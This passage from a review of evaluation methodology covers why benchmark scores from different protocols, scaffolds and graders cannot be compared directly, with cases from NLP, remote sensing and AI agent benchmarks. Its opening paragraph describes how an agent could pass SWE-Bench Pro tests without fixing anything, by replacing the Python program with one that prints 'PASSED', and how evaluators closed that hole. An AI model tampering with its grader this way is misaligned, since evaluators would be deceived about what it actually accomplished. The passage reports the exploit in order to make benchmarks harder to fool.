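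Agents can also interfere with the grader. The original SWE-Bench Pro software ran its tests on the virtual machine the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks without fixing anything by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED". They now copy the agent's patch to a clean machine before testing it. The old grader also wrongly failed 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 because the agents had edited a file that the hidden tests needed to change.

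OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were also broken. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, often because the tests required something the instructions didn't mention. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in the new version. A score from the old version, or from a run with open internet access, does not belong in the same column as this one.

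### Missing tasks and missing details

Some reported scores leave out part of the benchmark, which makes them harder to compare precisely with others. Epoch AI points out that in 2025 OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of technical difficulties with the rest. A model that solved 70% of those 477 tasks would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. Readers can calculate this range because OpenAI disclosed how many tasks it used.

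Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the study *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two reported SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model that differed by about ten points. The scores came from different scaffolds, and an afternoon of reading did not settle which one to cite.

One of them scored eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and four that introduced older benchmarks such as MMLU. It used five fields, each scored 0 for no disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 1 for full disclosure. A paper's overall score is the average of the fields that apply to it.

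| Field | What a reader should find | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | version, tasks used, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | tools, instructions, limits, exact software image | 0.44 | |
| Model settings | sampling, number of attempts, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
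| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models or identified the exact software image in which the agents worked. AgentBench scored highest of the eight, at 0.70, and SWE-bench scored 0.20. The scaffold field raises the agent papers' average, which would be 0.36 without it, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it pulls the average down.

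The audit also describes two recurring habits. In what it calls silent subsetting, a paper reports a benchmark score after running only some of the tasks, usually to save money, without stating how many it ran or how it chose them. In the other, a paper describes its grader but not the grader's version, so later readers cannot tell whether a change to the grader affected the scores. The audit does not count how often either happens.

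The audit is a pilot in which one person scored each paper once, using only the abstract and the public code page for two of them. It covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it does not show how well later papers document the scores they report.

### From a released score to a claim that one agent is better

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, distinguishes an agent's released score from the claim that it is better than the next agent in the ranking, which readers tend to confuse. The score is a fact about one evaluation, such as that the agent solved 396 of 500 tasks. The claim also requires that both agents attempted the same kinds of tasks, that the same grader judged them, and that the gap between them is too large to be due to chance.

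The last condition is hard to meet near the top of a ranking. Suppose that, out of n tasks, agent A alone solves a and agent B alone solves b. A's lead is (a − b)/n, and if the agents are about equally good, its standard error is roughly √(a + b)/n. If a is 31, b is 29 and n is 500, A leads by 0.4 points with a standard error of about 1.5 points. A would need a lead of about 3 points, or 15 tasks, to rule out chance.

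Huang tested all 45 pairs among the ten highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified, using records from June 2026. He gave each of the 12 software projects equal weight, since some contribute many more tasks than others, and required a lead of at least 2 points. Five pairs had a clear winner, 39 did not, and the result for the remaining pair depended on the weighting. After he corrected for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner. Equal weighting adds noise from projects with few tasks, so the raw scores might separate a few more pairs. One agent in an unresolved pair may still be better than the other.

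The weights can also change the order. Two agents with raw scores of 79.2 and 78.8 scored 76.8 and 78.0 with equal weights.

Other rankings failed on the other conditions. On AgentRewardBench, which covers web tasks, one of four agents had never attempted the tasks that involve images, so those tasks could not be used to rank all four. Human experts ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while a language model grader ranked GPT-4o first. On tau2-bench, the successor to TAU-bench, scores were 17.7 to 20.4 points higher when a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded than when agents had a single attempt. The gaps between neighbouring agents are usually much smaller, so a table that mixes the two measures does not rank agents reliably.

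### Comparing models or comparing products

Epoch AI describes two reasonable ways to test agents. To compare models, evaluators can run them all in a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent. To find out what the best available systems can do, they have to use leading products such as Claude Code, each with the model it was made for.

Like a common prompt, a common scaffold may suit one model better than another, as CORE-Agent suited Claude Opus 4.6. A simple scaffold seems to reduce this risk. On SWE-Serve, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 75.5 in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold. In their developers' own scaffolds, Opus 5 scored 69.8 (Claude Code) and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6 (Codex). The differences are three tasks and one task out of 53, so the developers' scaffolds may be no worse, but neither model scored lower in the simple one.

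A comparison of products reflects what a customer would get, including the developer's work on the scaffold. It should report cost and time beside each score, and it cannot show how much of a lead comes from the model. In the main results for SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4 in Claude Code and Kimi K3 scored 97.5 in mini-SWE-agent. Dan and colleagues label each score with its model, reasoning setting and scaffold, and call the combination a system. A table that copied only the model names and scores would appear to compare the models alone, even though they ran in different scaffolds.

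Zhang and colleagues propose running at least two models in at least two scaffolds and reporting every combination. This need not take more runs. By the reliability formula above, 100 runs per model will usually rank the models more reliably if they cover 50 tasks in two scaffolds rather than 100 tasks in one. The single scaffold is better only if T is more than 50 times as large as S.

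## What the cases share, and how to compare scores fairly

Each row of this table describes a case in which scores under one benchmark name came from different protocols or from unequal training.

| Case | What differed | Size of the effect | Did the order change? | How researchers found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation extraction (Taillé and colleagues) | Whether entity types count | 2.5 to 3.3 F1 points on ACE05, at most 0.3 on CoNLL04 | Probably, among published ACE05 systems | Papers, code, new training runs |
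| Events in text (Peng and colleagues) | Preprocessing script; correct or predicted triggers | −15.2 to +4.7 points for the script, 10 to 20 for the triggers | Yes | Papers, code, reruns |
| Events in text and images (Seeberger and colleagues) | Filtered tests, corrections from test answers, supplied links | Up to 30.0 points for one choice, 56.8 for all together | Yes | Papers, code, reruns |
| Security knowledge graphs (Hakim and Song) | Rule for matching triples | F1 from 0.16 to 0.70 for one output | Yes, in 11 of 45 pairs | Papers, re-scoring of stored outputs |
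| Translation (Post) | How the scorer splits text into units | 0.5 to 1.8 BLEU points | Yes, in an example by Marie and colleagues | Papers, re-scoring of stored outputs |
| Satellite images (Corley and colleagues) | Probably training and image preparation | 5 points or more in 47 of 252 combinations, 32.1 for CROMA | Yes, for CROMA and DOFA | Papers only |
| Image retrieval (Musgrave and colleagues) | Network, tuning, selection on test data | Claimed gains of over 100% shrank to under 5% | Yes, on bird photographs | Papers, code, reruns |
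| Reasoning models (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | Temperature, number of runs, computer | Up to 15 points for temperature, 8 for the computer | In part: some claimed leads vanished | Reruns |
| Multiple-choice questions (Hugging Face) | What the harness scores | 15 points for LLaMA-65B | Yes | Reruns |
| AI agents (Nadgir and colleagues) | Scaffold | 44 points for GPT-5.4 | Yes | Reruns |

Researchers mostly looked where they already suspected a problem, so these sizes are not typical of published comparisons. The satellite audit, which comes closest to a survey of a whole field, found a median gap of only 0.1 points, although copying may explain much of that agreement.

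Reading the papers can show that two scores disagree but seldom why. Corley and colleagues, for example, listed the CROMA gap without establishing its cause. Reading the code can reveal changes that a paper leaves out, such as the ACE05 sentences that one team had deleted. Finding out whether a baseline had too little tuning requires training it again. Re-scoring stored predictions is usually the experiment that takes the least work, since it doesn't require training or running a system, and the predictions stay the same while the scoring rule changes.

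### When a change of protocol reverses an order

For the same system output, some evaluation choices can raise a score but cannot lower it. A looser matching rule can turn errors into correct answers but not the reverse. Dropping test items that contain no events removes false predictions and does not change recall. Counting a task as solved when any of several attempts succeeds cannot lower the share of solved tasks. A reader who spots one of these choices knows which system it favours, even without knowing by how much.

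Preprocessing scripts, tokenization, question formats and scaffolds can move a score in either direction.

A new protocol reverses the order of two systems only if the trailing system gains more points than the leading one, by a margin larger than the original lead. On ACE05, switching from Strict to Boundaries added between 2.5 and 3.3 points to every model that Taillé and colleagues tested. If a table scores both systems by the same rule, the switch can reverse only leads of less than 0.8 points, at least for systems like these. If the table scores one system by Strict and the other by Boundaries, only one gets the gain, and leads of up to 3.3 points are in doubt.

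In other cases, the same change affects systems' scores much more unevenly. Moving from the ACE-DYGIE version of the event data to ACE-Full added 6.2 points to CLEVE's argument score and took 3.8 from PAIE's. This 10.0-point difference took PAIE from 1.7 points ahead of CLEVE to 8.3 behind. Large effects can also leave the ranking unchanged, as they did for CTINexus and CTIForge under seven matching rules.

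### Practices for authors

#### Rerun the closest baseline

A rerun of the most similar earlier system will probably not match its published score if the data or scoring differ. It also takes computing time and effort to get someone else's system running. Corley and colleagues add that if a rerun's score is far from the published one, the paper should point this out instead of quietly replacing the old number. Otherwise readers may mistake a failed reproduction for a weak baseline.

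Few authors rerun every competitor, as the counts of copied scores in language model reports and translation papers showed.

#### Mark each score as copied or rerun

Corley and colleagues want every baseline in a results table labelled either RERUN, with the settings used, or COPIED, with the source paper and its protocol. An entry for CROMA might read "62.2, copied from Jia and colleagues, UPerNet decoder, 60 passes over the data". A reader who had seen 30.1 elsewhere, with the note "20 passes", would know to check first whether training length explains the difference.

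The label takes up a column or a footnote. It keeps a record of a score's history when later papers copy the score, though it does not make two scores comparable. The proposal dates from 2026, so there is little evidence of uptake yet. The *Rufus-Air* report labels its copied scores in a similar way.

Agent scores may need one more label. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reserves the term "model capability" for scores that pass several checks. One check is that the model itself makes the critical decisions in a task, such as when to retry a failed request or submit an answer. If the scaffold's code makes some of these decisions, the score describes the model and scaffold together.

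#### Publish data statistics and scoring code

Taillé and colleagues ask papers to report at least the number of sentences, entities and relations, and details of the training and test sets. For CoNLL04, three sources give between 5,302 and 5,349 entities. Giorgi and colleagues give 14,193, although their count of relations, 2,048, is the same as Taillé and colleagues'. Their data or their way of counting must differ, which an F1 score would not show.

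Statistics take a few lines to report, but code takes longer to prepare. Data licences are a smaller obstacle than they seem, because they don't restrict the scripts.

Hakim and Song cite a finding that 60% of nearly 750 machine learning papers in security research published no code for their experiments. They also cite ACSAC, a conference that reviews authors' code and data, where participation in the review reached 90% but only 40% of the submitted packages ran. They therefore want papers to state the matching rule as well, precisely enough for a reader to reimplement it.

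#### Report the standard protocol beside a simplified one

Reporting both scores keeps readers from comparing a result on a simplified test with one on the full version. If the simplification affects only the scoring, as with Strict and Boundaries, authors only need to score the same predictions twice.

Reporting both scores takes more work when the simplified test supplies the answers from an earlier stage, because the authors then need a system for that stage too. Few papers on event arguments had reported both scores, but Peng and colleagues have released predicted triggers that spare authors this work.

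#### Report a range over protocols

Hakim and Song recommend reporting scores under several matching rules so that readers don't mistake an effect of the rule for a property of the system. If the predictions already exist, this adds one table to the paper. They also advise anyone choosing between tools to re-score the candidates on their own documents under at least two rules.

A table with a row for each system and a column for each protocol shows how much the scores vary and whether the ranking of systems changes. The highest and lowest scores alone are not enough, because an unreasonable protocol can widen the range, and the range does not show changes in ranking. Such tables still seem rare. OLMES comes close, since it tests every language model in two question formats, but it keeps only the higher score.

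#### Equalize and disclose tuning

Giving a baseline as many tuning attempts as the new method removes leads that come only from extra tuning. With one baseline, this can roughly double the computation needed for the comparison. With almost no extra work, authors can report how many settings they tried for each system and which data they used to choose the best one.

Corley and colleagues also ask for at least three complete training runs when each run takes little compute. Each run should vary the starting weights, data order and random changes to training images together, so no separate experiments are needed. For tests that take a lot of compute, they accept a single run, provided the paper says so and does not claim a clear improvement unless the gain probably exceeds normal variation.

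Some image retrieval papers now tune the rival methods too, but the 2018 papers that Dodge, Card and colleagues checked disclosed too little.

#### Use a versioned harness

A shared evaluation program settles many choices at once, and its version number identifies them. Corley and colleagues point to EleutherAI's harness, which gives each task definition a version number so that readers can tell a score on version 0.1 of MMLU from one on version 0.0. The main drawback is that somebody has to maintain the program for years.

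Shared programs such as SacreBLEU and EleutherAI's harness have spread further than the other practices. Both save their users work, which probably helps explain why authors adopted them more readily than checklists.

A version has to identify something that cannot change. Moghadasi and Ghaderi explain that developers can replace a Docker image, a packaged copy of a test environment, without changing its name tag. The image's digest, a code computed from its contents, changes whenever the contents change. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) asks for similar precision about the operating system, applications and scaffold when an agent operates a desktop computer.

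Even a benchmark's official software can contain several protocols. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that the average reward on TAU-bench, on a scale of 0 to 1, differed by 0.267 between scaffolds that came with the benchmark. A paper that used the official software therefore still has to name the scaffold.

### Evaluation Cards and the 5% rule

Most of these practices have to be followed before a paper is published, but *Evaluation Cards* works with scores that are already public. Its developers reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. They then built a website that collects about 102,000 results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Software fills in the details from existing records because researchers have not widely adopted earlier forms that they had to complete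 by hand.

The website stores each score under a path with up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite index, the benchmark, a subset of it, and the metric. The claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, for example, turns out to be its accuracy on the "advanced-math" part of a smaller set called MATH-500, as published by the company Artificial Analysis. Four automatic checks accompany the scores:

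- *Reproducibility.* The check looks for the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agents it also looks for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.
- *Completeness.* The software calculates how many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its results contain information.
- *Provenance.* The website shows whether the model's developer or someone else reported the score, and lists risks associated with the benchmark.
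- *Comparability.* The software flags scores for the same model, benchmark and metric if they lie too far apart.

Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% failed the reproducibility check. Developers' own reports omitted the most settings. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' records contained none of the required settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6%.

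The comparability check flags a group of scores if

(highest score − lowest score) / (metric's maximum − metric's minimum) > 0.05

Scores can seldom be compared between organizations, because only one party has reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. In 181 groups, several organizations had reported the same metric, and 94 of these groups exceeded the threshold. Some of the 94 may be false matches that combine scores from two different tests, because the software identified benchmarks correctly only 77.4% of the time in a sample that the developers checked by hand.

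Relation extraction is a good test of the rule because the cause and size of the effect are known. Suppose one organization reports the span-based BERT model on ACE05 at 59.6 under Strict, another reports it at 62.9 under Boundaries, and both call the metric "F1". The spread is 3.3 / 100 = 0.033, so the software doesn't flag it. Nor would it flag any of the four models that Taillé and colleagues trained. But 3.3 points is larger than the gap between the two best published Strict scores in their list, 62.8 and 60.2. If the records called the metrics "Strict F1" and "Boundaries F1", the software could store them under different paths and would not compare them. The rule would also miss all the tokenization differences that Post measured.

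The rule also raises false alarms because it ignores random variation. DeepSeek's small R1-Distill model had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs on the 2024 AIME. The difference between two runs of the same model under the same protocol therefore has a standard deviation of 4.8 × √2 ≈ 6.8 points, so it exceeds five points almost half the time.

The formula for comparing organizations has another weakness. It sorts reports by whether they come from the developer, third parties or collaborations, and averages the scores within each category. Read literally, it would average the scores of two third parties even when they disagree. Both CROMA scores came from third parties, so only the separate check between setups could flag their 32.1-point gap, and only if the records listed a difference in setup.

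A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, and the absence of one does not show that two scores are comparable. The developers suggest thresholds for individual metrics as a possible extension, which could account for the variation between runs and the size of known protocol effects.

### Comparing two published numbers

A reader who cannot rerun anything can still work through four steps:

1. Check each component. For both scores, write down the task, data version and split, inputs, matching rule, averaging and training resources. For agents, add the scaffold, the limits on each run and the date. If a paper does not state something, treat it as unknown and not as equal.
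2. Predict the direction of the bias. Work out which system each difference favours, or note that it could favour either.
3. Compare the gap with known protocol effects. Look for an experiment that measured the same difference on the same benchmark, preferably with similar systems, and allow for variation between runs.
4. Decide whether to rank, bound or decline. Rank the systems if the gap is clearly larger than these effects. If the direction of the bias is known, state a bound on the score or the lead. Otherwise decline to compare them.

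Two systems from 2019 illustrate this. Wadden and colleagues reported a relation F1 of 63.4 on ACE05. Xiaoya Li and colleagues, who treated extraction as answering a series of questions, reported 60.2. The list by Taillé and colleagues and their descriptions of the systems supply most of the details:

| Component | Wadden and colleagues | Xiaoya Li and colleagues | Which score benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
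| Task | Find entities and relations | Find entities and relations | Neither |
| Data | ACE05, no full statistics | ACE05, no full statistics | Unknown |
| Inputs | Text | Text | Neither |
| Matching rule | Boundaries | Strict | Wadden and colleagues' |
| Averaging | Micro-F1 | Micro-F1 | Neither |
| Training resources | BERT, perhaps also labels for phrases that refer to the same thing | BERT | Perhaps Wadden and colleagues' |

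Wadden and colleagues' reported lead is 3.2 points, but the known difference in matching rule favours them. In the experiment by Taillé and colleagues, the looser rule added 2.5 to 3.3 points. Subtracting that would put Wadden and colleagues' Strict score between 60.1 and 60.9, and their lead between −0.1 and 0.7. Scores from single training runs on ACE05 had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.4 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 to 2.0 points. The adjusted lead is smaller than that, so these scores don't justify ranking the systems on relations.

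The estimate could be too harsh on Wadden and colleagues. Their entity F1 was 88.6, against about 86 for the BERT models in the experiment, so their system may have assigned fewer wrong types and gained less from the looser rule. They released their code, so anyone with access to ACE05 could replace the estimate with a measurement by scoring the system's output under Strict.

The same two papers can be ranked on entities. Researchers agree that a correct entity prediction needs the right position and type, so the difference between Strict and Boundaries does not affect these scores. Wadden and colleagues lead by 88.6 to 84.8, and this 3.8-point gap is probably too large to be chance if both papers used the same data.

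On the older ACE04 dataset, a reader can rank two systems on relations despite the mixed rules. Luan and colleagues reported 59.7 under Boundaries, and Xiaoya Li and colleagues reported 49.4 under Strict. Li and Ji's system, the only one in the list with both scores on ACE04, gained 3.0 points from the looser rule. If Luan and colleagues' system gained about as much, it would still lead by roughly seven points under Strict. This comparison ranks complete systems and does not show which part of the better one was responsible.

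### Objections to standard protocols

Running a large agent benchmark in full costs thousands of dollars per model, according to Moghadasi and Ghaderi. Authors can spend less by rerunning one baseline instead of all of them, or only a sample of the tasks. Rerunning a competitor on 100 random tasks out of 500 costs about a fifth as much. If the model solves about half the tasks, the result will usually fall within nine points of its score on all 500. That is just precise enough to detect a difference like the ten-point gap between two SWE-bench Verified scores that prompted Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit. The check is more precise if the original evaluators published the outcome of each task, because authors can then compare results on the same 100 tasks.

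Closed models pose a harder problem. Companies can change the model behind a name without notice, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi want papers to give the date of each run. Even a model that is still available may not accept the original settings. Hakim and Song tried to run all their hosted models at a temperature of 0.1, but one company's current models rejected the setting and another's allowed only the default value. A third company's model accepted the setting but barely applied it, and repeating a prompt reproduced less than two-fifths of the triples. They left such models out because they could not state the test conditions.

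Authors cannot prevent any of this, but they can publish the outputs they received. Others could then rescore them with a different matching rule, although they could not test a different prompt. If a model is no longer available and nobody kept its outputs, the best evidence left is a copied score, reported with its source and protocol.

A fixed standard can also preserve a poor protocol, though some arbitrary choices do little harm. For example, the scoring program that parsing researchers share ignores punctuation and treats two kinds of phrase as equivalent. Other choices would be defensible, but comparisons between parsers stayed fair. Post notes that the scores were still unreliable for judging whether one language is harder to parse than another.

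Researchers also disagree about whether a standard should follow common practice. Taillé and colleagues argue for Strict evaluation partly because it is common practice. Peng and colleagues recommend ACE-Full because it keeps the most complete annotations, although few papers had used it. Following common practice preserves more comparisons with earlier results, but choosing the fullest annotations gives a more complete test.

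Corley and colleagues would limit the damage from a bad choice by giving the shared tests version numbers, adding data from other places and times, and letting researchers propose new tasks. *Evaluation Cards* requires 21 days of public comment on substantial changes to its format. After a change that alters the meaning of a field, the old and new versions run side by side for at least 90 days. A standard may also need different rules for different tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* warns against banning internet access everywhere, since some tasks require an agent to look things up.

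A new standard also makes old results less useful. Seeberger and colleagues acknowledge that their strict protocol may hinder direct comparison with earlier work. Subtracting a fixed amount from the old scores would not make them comparable, because the strict protocol lowered some systems' scores much more than others'.

Authors can connect old and new results by running their system and one older system under both protocols. Old scores remain comparable where their protocols match, and a score under a stricter matching rule is still a lower bound on the score under a looser one. Post avoided much of the problem by building SacreBLEU around the processing that the WMT competition already used, so new scores could still be compared with earlier competition results. Publishing system outputs helps even more, because researchers can rescore them under rules introduced later.
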